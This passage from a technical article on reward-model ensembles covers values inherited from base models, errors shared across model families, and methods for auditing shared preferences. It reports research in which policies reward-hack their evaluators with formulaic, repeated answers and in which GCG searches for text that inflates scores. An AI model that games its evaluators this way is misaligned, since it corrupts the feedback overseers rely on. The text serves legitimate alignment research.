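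They tested this score on a preference they had planted. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". Then they compared the altered model with the original using eight candidate scores, to see which would rank the ten words highest. Four recovered all ten when the prompts had the same chat format as in training. The weighted score was one of two that also did best without that format, and another advantage is that swapping the two models simply reverses its ranking. The test was easy because the altered model answered every held-out prompt with one of the planted words, and a fainter preference might be harder to recover.

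For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the implicit reward that leads from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B is highest for "Freedom" among 85,517 shared tokens. It is second lowest for "Love" and lowest for the double asterisk that marks bold type. The reward model discussed earlier, whose score for "LOVE" roughly doubled when GCG added asterisks, was built on Gemma 2 2B, so it may have inherited its preference for bold type as well.

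Other tokens fit the contrast less well. "That", "Un" and "Cur" rank right after "Freedom", presumably as the openings of longer answers, and "Friend" ranks sixth on the Llama side.

"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally widened with size. Larger models don't necessarily have stronger values, because the score depends on probability and also grows if larger models put more of their probability on a single answer.

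### Identical data, different bases

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The data was either about 77,000 pairs from a public Skywork collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and used it to score the model's whole vocabulary.

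With the Skywork data, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints but didn't close, then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578, even though the Llama-based model's ranking kept changing. Between step 4,000 and the end, about one pair of tokens in eight switched order in that ranking (τ was about 0.75).

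Training on the preference data brought the two models' scores closer together. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

More data helped, and it made little difference which collection the data came from. The gap between Llama and Gemma closed at roughly 100,000 pairs. Two other results suggest that this number is no general threshold:

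- **Qwen.** A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap to the others did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it was still there after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.
- **GRM.** Published GRM reward models built on Gemma and Llama still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the base model's ability to write text. It may also preserve the base model's values, but nobody has tested this separately.

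Christian and colleagues point out that they studied only two dimensions of value in models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and that overcoming inherited differences in many dimensions at once might take more data. One-word answers also limit what this kind of study can test. The researchers trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, so full fine-tuning might erase more of what a model inherited. They also fixed the random seeds, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary between runs.

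### What a second base model exposes

In a finetune ensemble of five Gemma-based reward models trained on the Skywork pairs, all five would probably rank communion words well above agency words. A researcher who trusted the first premise would attribute this ranking to the raters' preferences. But a Llama-based model trained on the same pairs gives a different ranking, so the pairs alone can't have produced the Gemma models' ranking.

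The earlier breakdown splits scores into an overall mean, a base effect and a seed residual. An ensemble with a single base model gives no way to estimate the base effect, so the overall mean includes everything the members inherited from that base, along with what they learned from the data. Adding members with a second base moves part of what was inherited into the base effect, where it is visible.

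This doesn't establish which family is closer to what the raters wanted. Since the data moved both models towards the middle, the raters' preferences may lie between them. An average over families doesn't estimate where, because adding Qwen-based members would move it towards communion and adding Llama-based ones would move it back.

The invented word "sonder" had looked like a quirk of the smallest Gemma-based model in the 2025 study. In the controlled runs, it was also the top token of the Gemma-based model that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, as early as step 1,000, and variants of it were still near the top at the end. The preference is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one seed. It could come from either the base model or the data, because both Gemma-based models learned partly from Skywork data and Llama 3's vocabulary has no single token for the word.

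The Qwen-based model's highest-scoring token at the end of training was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "merchantability", which is common in software licences. One run can't show whether this possible quirk came from Qwen, the data or the seed.

### Four families that accepted the same wrong solutions

Combining different model families helps only with errors that the families do not share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tested this under strong optimisation. A policy learned school mathematics from other models' "Yes" answers to the question "Is the answer correct?", and the researchers used the true answers only to track accuracy.

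With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained with the true answers. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or declaring it the only logical conclusion. The researchers compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests.

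Averaging the scores of four evaluators (the policy itself and one fixed model from each of three other families) smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found templates that most of the evaluators rewarded.

When log-probabilities are averaged, a single evaluator can sharply lower the combined score. If three evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the average corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. A policy therefore gains most from texts that all four evaluators score highly, and such texts evidently existed for wrong answers.

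These evaluators were small language models answering a fixed question, not reward models trained on preference pairs, and all four may have had a tendency to say yes that a trained reward model lacks. One of the four was also the policy, though an earlier test had found little difference between a fixed evaluator and one that changes with the policy. The experiment shows that different model families can share an exploitable weakness, but not how often reward models do.

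### How far errors correlate across families

Several groups have measured shared errors more broadly, mostly with language models that answer questions or act as judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, their answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

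On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and a shared base architecture added about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so most of the excess over chance did not come from a shared developer or architecture. More accurate models agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for both factors.

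Some of this agreement is harmless. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Models from different companies can also have a connection that isn't public. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

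For judges, a standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many judges join, the result can't exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on classifying the logical relation between two sentences, using items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The three most correlated pairs of judges, led by Claude and Gemini, each combined models from different families. Shared difficulty explained only a small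 part of the correlation.

Preference pairs are closer to what reward models score. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a much lower correlation among small open-weight models from five families, but a higher one among the strongest judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each of these three got more than 90% of the RewardBench pairs right, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

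Two other measurements come from less closely related tasks. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 models that answer questions about images, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Events that surprise everyone raise the correlation between forecasters' errors, but this is also true of human forecasters, whose errors usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

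| Models compared | Task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight judges | Preference pairs | Not applicable | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier judges | Preference pairs | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.9 of 6 |
| Kohli, nine judges | Preference pairs | About 0.54 | About 0.43 | 2.0 of 9 |
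| Kohli, nine judges | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| *Hidden Clones*, 17 models | Questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.9 of 17 (by a different formula) |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three models | Forecasts | Not applicable | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

The correlations depend heavily on the task and the models, so none of them can be assumed to hold for an ensemble of reward models that nobody has measured. But in every row that allows the comparison, switching to another model family lowers the correlation modestly or not at all.

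A difference in ability lowered the correlation between judges' errors far more. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. This is partly because judges with very different error rates can't have perfectly correlated errors. But for these two, with average error rates of 11% and 34%, the maximum is about 0.49, so 0.07 is still very low. An ensemble that includes a weaker member may therefore catch some errors that the strong ones share, but it would also raise many false alarms.

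### Shared preference data and shared web text

Reward models built on different base models are often trained on the same preference pairs, so an error in those pairs can affect all of them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3, all trained on the Skywork collection. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon, vagueness or length, then recorded which version people preferred and which the reward models scored higher.

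For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges more than half the time. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

The training data contained hints of some of these preferences. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used lists or similar structure, they preferred it 65.5% of the time. The small imbalance for jargon may reflect something else that raters liked about those answers, but a reward model can still learn to reward the jargon itself. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version lost, the models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness.

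That is good evidence that data can change these preferences, but weaker evidence that the Skywork data caused them. Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude also favoured vague answers when used as judges. The published results are averages over the four reward models, so they don't show whether all four had each bias.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, which allow a rough comparison of base models and training. In one test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right. The table shows how often the model then scored the suggested answer higher.

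| Reward model | Base model | Training | Sided with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3 | Skywork V2 | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 | Skywork V2 | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3 | Skywork V2 | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 | Allen Institute for AI | 58% |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa | OpenAssistant | 63% |

All five models, which come from three base families, share the error to some degree. Its size varied more with the training than with the base model. The two models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 27 percentage points, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by only 7. Christian and colleagues found the opposite for agency and communion, where the base model mattered more than the source of the data. An ensemble built on different base families but trained on one dataset would expose a value inherited from a base model, but could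 miss an error like this one.

The responses in preference data may also link reward models built on different bases, since language models wrote many of them, often models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fein and colleagues found that scores from all five reward models correlated slightly with how typical a text was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to recognise the style of the models that wrote their training data. Changing the base would not remove such a preference if the new reward model learned from the same texts.

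Researchers can separate the effects of the base model from those of the preference data by training a reward model on every combination of several base models and datasets. A preference that appears with one base model across all the datasets was probably inherited from that model, while one that appears only with a particular dataset, across all the base models, probably comes from the data. A preference that appears in every combination might reflect what all the raters wanted or web text that all the base models were trained on.

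The evidence that shared web text causes correlated errors is mostly circumstantial. Developers train on much of the same internet, and errors correlate even between models whose makers have no known code or preference data in common. Hossain and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that preference training makes judges alike, by fine-tuning three small models. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, but the models received only 100 training steps on about 200 pairs, far less than a commercial model receives. A direct test would need base models pretrained on separate text, which none of these studies had.

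## Why the members' scores cannot reveal an error they all share

An ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members picked up from shared preference data or web text. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) proves this in one line of algebra. The set-up of the proof also explains what averaging scores, measuring disagreement and adding members can achieve.

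### Quality, offset and error

Take one prompt, and let r_j be the rescaled score that member j gives to a response. The score splits into three parts:

r_j = q + b_j + e_j.

Here q is the response's true quality, meaning the rating it would get from the people whose judgments the members should learn. The offset b_j is the free constant in member j's scores for this prompt. The error e_j is the rest of the score. It varies between responses and averages zero over the responses being considered, because b_j includes any constant part of the error.

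The error splits further, into a part c that all members have in common and a part u_j of member j's own:

e_j = c + u_j.

If every member overrates padded answers, the excess is part of c, but if only one member overrates answers that end with a proverb, the excess is part of that member's u_j. In the simplest case, c and the u_j are all uncorrelated with one another, every member's error has variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. Then c has variance ρσ² and each u_j has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

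### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

The rest of the argument needs only two facts about variance: the variance of a sum of unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, and dividing a quantity by J divides its variance by J².

The mean error of J members is c plus the average of their own parts. Averaging leaves c as it was. The own parts have a total variance of J(1 − ρ)σ², which becomes (1 − ρ)σ²/J after division by J². Adding the two gives

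Var(mean error) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Every member's score contains q and c, so subtracting the mean removes both. If the members also have the same offset, only their own parts are left, and the expected disagreement is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If the offsets differ, they add to the disagreement, which is what happened with the ten scoring heads on one frozen network.

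Dividing σ² by the variance of the mean error gives the effective number of members, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the same formula as for the independent votes of a panel of judges. For five members with σ = 1, the three quantities are:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mean error | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Effective number of members | 5 | 1.67 |

When the errors become correlated, the variance of the mean error triples and the disagreement between members halves. Someone who took low disagreement as a good sign would choose the worse ensemble.

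The first two rows add up to 1, the variance of a single member's error, in both columns. This is an instance of an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995 and that *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) restates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement.

The identity holds for any set of scores and any true value. Computing the disagreement doesn't require the true value, but computing the other two terms does. A disagreement of 0.4 among five members could therefore mean σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, in which case the error of the mean has a variance of 0.6, or σ² = 0.5 and ρ = 0, in which case it has a variance of 0.1.

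Adding members can't reduce the variance of the mean error below ρσ², because that term doesn't depend on J. At ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the variance is 0.6 with five members, 0.55 with ten and 0.505 with a hundred, and the effective number of members never exceeds 2.

### The same scores with a different true quality

Let h be any function that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

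(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j.

If the true quality and the shared error change in ways that cancel out, all the scores stay the same. So does any statistic computed from them, such as their mean, their spread or the correlation between two members. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone how much of what the members share is quality and how much is error, even with more members, more prompts or a better statistic.

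Suppose that half of the responses to a prompt are in prose and half are lists with the same content, and that every member gives prose −1 and lists 1. At least three accounts of people's tastes fit these scores perfectly:

| | Quality of prose | Quality of lists | Error on prose | Error on lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like lists | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| People don't care | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
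| People dislike lists | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The members have no error in the first row and a large one in the last. The same question arises in practice with the T5 policies that drifted towards lists, because the members' scores could not show whether the lists were an improvement.

A shared preference for length could also be either a taste or an error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments with two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both methods lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. A researcher who treated every shared preference for length as an error would remove something people sometimes want.

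*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes a related problem for language models used as judges. Two models may agree because each worked out the answer, because both saw the test questions in training, or because they share a training pipeline, and their agreement looks the same in all three cases.

### Getting round the limit with assumptions

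The proof allows h to be any function, so ruling some functions out in advance can make the problem solvable. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this for panels of language model judges. It explains how the judges' scores vary together using a few hidden factors, each affecting several judges, and direct links between particular judges. One factor should be quality, and others might be verbosity or style. *CARE* then weights the judges by how closely they follow the quality factor. Across 12 public benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

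The calculation doesn't label the factors. By default, Zhao and colleagues assume that the factor behind the most shared variation is quality. When that is doubtful, one of their alternatives is to use a small set of examples rated by people. The default can't test the first premise, that what the members have in common reflects the objective, because it assumes a version of that premise.

A method that compares the members' scores could detect a preference for lists that only the members with base model A have, because that preference changes only their scores. If a preference for padding raises every member's score equally, the method would count it as part of quality, which also raises every member's score.

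### Why a search makes the error larger

Because of the selection effect, a search for high scores favours responses with large errors. Suppose someone uses best-of-n sampling with K responses and the members' average score. The chosen response's mean error can't be larger than the largest mean error among the K responses. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected value of that largest error is at most

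√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the mean error and log is the natural logarithm.

The derivation starts from a property of a normally distributed error z with mean zero and variance v: for any positive number λ, the average of e^(λz) is e^(λ²v/2). If M is the largest of K such errors, e^(λM) is one of K positive terms, so it can't exceed their sum, and its average is at most K · e^(λ²v/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, so e^(λ · average of M) is no larger than the average of e^(λM). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

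average of M ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K).

For K = 1,000, log K is 6.9. With five members and σ = 1, the bound is 1.7 if the members' errors are uncorrelated (v = 0.2) and 2.9 if their correlation is 0.5 (v = 0.6). If the errors are normal and independent across responses, the expected maximum is somewhat lower, about 1.4 and 2.5. For a response chosen at random, the mean error is typically only 0.45 or 0.77. The expected loss of quality relative to the best of the 1,000 responses is at most twice the bound.

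In the correlated case, a sixth member with the same correlation would repeat about 83% of the chosen response's expected mean error, by the formula given earlier for held-back scores. Disagreement among the members would not reveal the error, because under this statistical model their differences from their mean are unrelated to the mean error. A response chosen for its high average therefore has the same expected disagreement, 0.4, as any other. The T5 reward models disagreed more as policy training went on, so real errors don't follow this statistical model exactly.

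The bound also depends on assumptions that a strong search can break, such as that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. In heavy-tailed distributions, extreme values are more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that if the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. If errors have heavier tails than quality does, the highest scores will mostly reflect error. A variance estimated from ordinary responses can't rule this out.

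The responses must also come from a source for which the error variance is known. The search may use earlier scores to choose new responses, but only if the errors of each new response still average zero and have thin tails, given the search's history. Afrin and Shihab warn that policy training can violate this condition by moving the policy to texts on which the members are badly calibrated. GCG can violate it too, because it searches for such texts directly.

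Knowing the correlation between each pair of members' errors isn't enough to predict how often all members fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them have uncorrelated errors. If all three are independent, they are all wrong one time in eight. But if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both wrong or both right, they are all wrong one time in four, even though every pairwise correlation is still zero. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the general result and tests how much it matters for 67 language models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model with normally distributed hidden variables, fitted to every pairwise correlation, predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are few, but even the low end of the 95% interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

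### Noise in the anchor

An anchor is a measure of response quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer. It can distinguish quality from an error that all the members share, but few anchors are perfect, and their mistakes distort the result.

Suppose the anchor's score is q + η, where η is noise with variance τ² that is unrelated to the members' errors. Subtracting the anchor's score from a member's score, after removing the offset, gives e_j − η instead of e_j. The same η enters every member's measured error, so it looks like an error they all share. This inflates the measured variance of the mean error by τ² but doesn't change the disagreement between members.

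The effect can be large. If five members have uncorrelated errors with σ = 1, the variance of their mean error is 0.2. Measuring against an anchor with τ² = 0.5 raises the apparent variance of each member's error to 1.5 and that of the mean error to 0.7. The effective number of members then appears to be 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1, instead of 5.

Mistakes in an answer key have the same effect, so some studies check for it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports strongly correlated errors among models that estimated quantities with known answers. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes in the key, but removing these changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. Hossain and colleagues instead added mistakes by randomly flipping some of the reference labels for their ten judges. Raising the share of flipped labels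 from 1% to 10% increased the average error correlation, as the algebra predicts, but only from 0.208 to 0.226.

A second anchor can remove the distortion. Measure the mean error once with each anchor and multiply the two results:

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂.

If the two anchors' noise terms average zero and are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the last three terms average zero over many responses, leaving only the average of ē², which is the variance of the mean error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance was 0.625. As τ² went from 0 to 1, the estimate with one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate with two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

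The correction depends on the two anchors making independent errors. If they make the same mistakes, η₁η₂ doesn't average to zero and some of the distortion remains. If an anchor also shares the members' errors, subtracting it can hide the shared error instead of exaggerating it. For example, two anchors that are reward models and both reward padding would give padded answers high scores, just as the ensemble does. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

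### The audits

Afrin and Shihab applied these measures to five public reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. In one audit, two small language models wrote the responses, the reward models chose the best of 32, and a reward model from the Llama family served as the anchor. The table compares a single DeBERTa model with an ensemble of four models that included DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral.

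| Language model that wrote the responses | Members | Overestimate of the chosen response | Quality lost compared with the best of 32 | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | 4 | 0.69 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

Four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging their scores reduced the overestimate by a third to almost a half, but it reduced the loss in quality by only 10% to 16%.

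The true effective number could be higher than the estimate, because a single learned anchor supplied the measure of quality. If the anchor's noise had a variance of 0.5 on the same scale, the effective number for the SmolLM2 responses would be about 2.0 instead of 1.56. If the anchor shared some of the members' errors, that would push the estimate too high.

In another audit, Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible ensembles of the five reward models on school mathematics problems, where answers can be checked exactly. Of 32 responses to each test problem, the one with the highest average score from all five models was correct for 10% of problems, although about 37% had at least one correct response. Ensembles of five did better than single models by 2.8 percentage points. No other way of combining the scores led to significantly better choices than the plain average, including taking the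 minimum, subtracting a penalty for disagreement and using the method of Zhao and colleagues. The language model that wrote the responses solved only 3% of the problems, so these comparisons rest on few correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab compared two anchors, reward models from outside the ensemble, and found that they disagreed on open-ended prompts. The anchors, one from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family, gave rankings with a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a response that one anchor rated highly tended to get a low rating from the other. At least one of them must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts, and no exact check exists for those prompts to show which.

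Afrin and Shihab also tried to use the two-anchor estimate to set an upper limit on the chosen response's error that would hold with a stated probability. They tested this on the mathematics problems with 80 pairs of responses, in 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and number of candidates. The typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. Every limit came out as large as the scale allowed, so none was informative. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

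### The two premises again

The first premise was that any preference shared by all the independently trained members comes from the objective the preference data taught. Members that share a base model, preference pairs or web text aren't independent. Even if the data taught the shared preference, people may not have wanted it, and the identification limit means the scores can't show whether they did.

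In the invented example with four members, T1 (short and correct) and T4 (padded) received the same scores, with a disagreement of 0.0125. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the members' average squared error on each text is at least 0.0125. It is exactly 0.0125 for T1 if T1 deserves its average score of 2.25, but 10.6 for T4 if T4 deserves −1.

Agreement between models is still evidence, but it tends to be weaker when there are fewer ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four language models from different families solve the same problems separately. The four never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 competition mathematics problems, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of the questions in a broad knowledge test, both multiple-choice. A wrong answer to an open-ended mathematics problem can be almost any number, so models that agree are usually right.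 A reward model's score can only be too high or too low, so several models can much more easily be wrong in the same way.

Kohli's nine judges chose among three labels. They matched the human majority 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% of the time when they were split. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the unanimous items, but Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1%.

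The first premise holds only in a weaker form, that a preference shared by all members is unlikely to be an accident of one member's training. In a finetune ensemble, such agreement rules out only accidents of the fine-tuning seed.

The second premise was that a quirk is an accident of one member's training. This is false if that member learned something the others missed, as could happen with the colours of the rainbow. It is also false if that member has a different base model or different preference data, because another training run with the same base model and data would probably reproduce the preference.

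If the members disagree about a text, at least one of them is wrong about it, provided that they were all meant to learn the same people's judgments and that their scores are on a common scale with the offsets removed. Two members that rank the same two responses in opposite orders can't both be right, whatever their scales.

The scores also set a minimum for the size of the error. T3, the answer that ends with a proverb, received 2.6 from A1 and 0.2, 0.0 and 0.3 from the others, so at least one member is off by 1.3 or more, whatever the correct score is. If the correct score is 0.2, A1's score is 2.4 points too high. If it is 2.6, A1 is right and the other three scores are each at least 2.3 points too low.

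## Checking shared preferences against evidence from outside the ensemble

When every member of an ensemble scores a text highly, a researcher still has to find out whether people would rate it highly too. The same problem applies to low scores. Several published reward models penalised the names of ethnic and sexual groups, and the scores alone can't show whether any rater wanted that. The checks below use evidence other than the members' scores.

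### Asking people

The most direct check is to mix the texts that the models agree in scoring highest or lowest with ordinary responses to the same prompts, hide the scores, and ask people which they prefer. The results can rule out either that people endorse a preference the models share or that they reject it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of answers for each of five features and took the majority of three judgments per pair. For four of the features, they paid one dollar per judgment, or about $300 per feature before platform fees. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a percentage is about 10 points either way.

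People and reward models both usually preferred answers with lists, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of those answer pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used training to weaken this shared preference, the disagreement rose to 17.3%.

Raters can also approve a real error, because someone who can't check a claim may like a confident falsehood as much as the reward models do. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF made answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

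### Counting features in the preference data

Another check is to compare how often a feature occurs in the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the shared extremes. If it is much more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, the models could have learned the preference from the data. If the two rates are equal, as they were for lists in the T5 experiments, the data do not obviously explain the preference, and the base model or a correlated feature is a more likely cause.

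Counting takes very little work for anyone who has the data. It could also test the suspicion that group names get low scores because they appear mostly in rejected responses.

*UNMASK* (2026) automates such comparisons. It looked for features that separate chosen from rejected responses in each part of RewardBench 2. It measured each feature by its odds ratio, which is the odds that a response with the feature was chosen divided by the odds for a response without it. Apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 in the safety part, and length had an odds ratio of 2.0 even in the Ties part. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. This could mean either that no feature separates the responses there or that the method couldn't express one that does. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) learn the descriptions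 of a dataset's features from the data, so the auditor doesn't have to list them beforehand.

A difference in frequency doesn't show what raters were responding to, and nearly equal frequencies don't rule out the data as the source of a preference. Biasing less than 1% of the preference data can be enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format, and a count could easily miss an imbalance that small.

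### Changing one feature at a time

Controlled rewrites test whether the feature itself raises the score. A language model writes two versions of an answer that should differ only in the feature, and the effect is

average of [r(x, y_with) − r(x, y_without)].

Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt removes the free constant for that prompt. To test the group names, an auditor could take harmless answers that mention a group, replace the name with another group's, and measure the difference in score. This would help rule out the explanation that the names score badly only because of the abuse around them.

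The main cost is the calls to language models, and the main risk is that the rewriter changes more than the intended feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, so both versions carry traces of the rewriter. Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three companies. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first finds the passage that shows the feature, then edits around it. A language model judge gave its removals 9.3 out of 10 for changing nothing else, compared with 8.0 for a plain instruction to remove the feature.

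Rewriters can also fail to add the feature. When Wang and colleagues tested long bullet points in place of short ones, only 77% of the rewritten answers had them. A feature's effect can also depend on the topic. The reward model they studied preferred lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. Even a clean result shows only what a reward model rewards, so researchers also need to check what people want.

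### Using questions with known answers

If a question has a known answer, the auditor can hold correctness fixed and vary everything else. Fein and colleagues state the order that a reward model should follow if it can answer the question:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

The shared preference for unhedged wrong answers violates the last part of this order, and Fein and colleagues didn't need human raters to show it.

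The same approach can distinguish knowledge from mere agreement with the user. AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with 99.6% of the user's correct suggestions, but it also agreed with most of the wrong ones, so the high rate is weak evidence of knowledge. Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with 96% of correct suggestions and far less often with wrong ones.

Fein and colleagues also found that all five models favoured answers in particular positions in a list of options. DeBERTa strongly preferred the last position, while the newer models preferred other positions. All the models in an ensemble can therefore share a kind of error without that error making them agree on any one text.

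These tests are easy to run because answer keys already exist for thousands of questions. They can rule out correctness as the sole explanation for a shared preference. But warmth and tone have no answer key, and a model that behaves well on school mathematics may not on personal advice.

### Bringing in evaluators trained on other data

A reward model trained on different preference data can expose an error that came from the original data. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether a reward model favored the keyword "AI", using pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword and one without. The reward model preferred the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of pairs, while four outside reward models more often preferred the one without it.

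Checking a shared preference against a reward model from outside the ensemble takes little effort, because many reward models are public. If the outside model agrees with the ensemble, the preference is unlikely to be peculiar to one dataset. It could still come from a common base model, from web text, or from language models that wrote responses for both datasets.

Language models used as judges also make errors. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models matched people more closely than these judges did. An auditor who relied on the judges would have concluded that flattery improves an answer. As with the two-anchor method, it is safer to combine checks that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as human ratings and an answer key.

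### Letting language models propose the features

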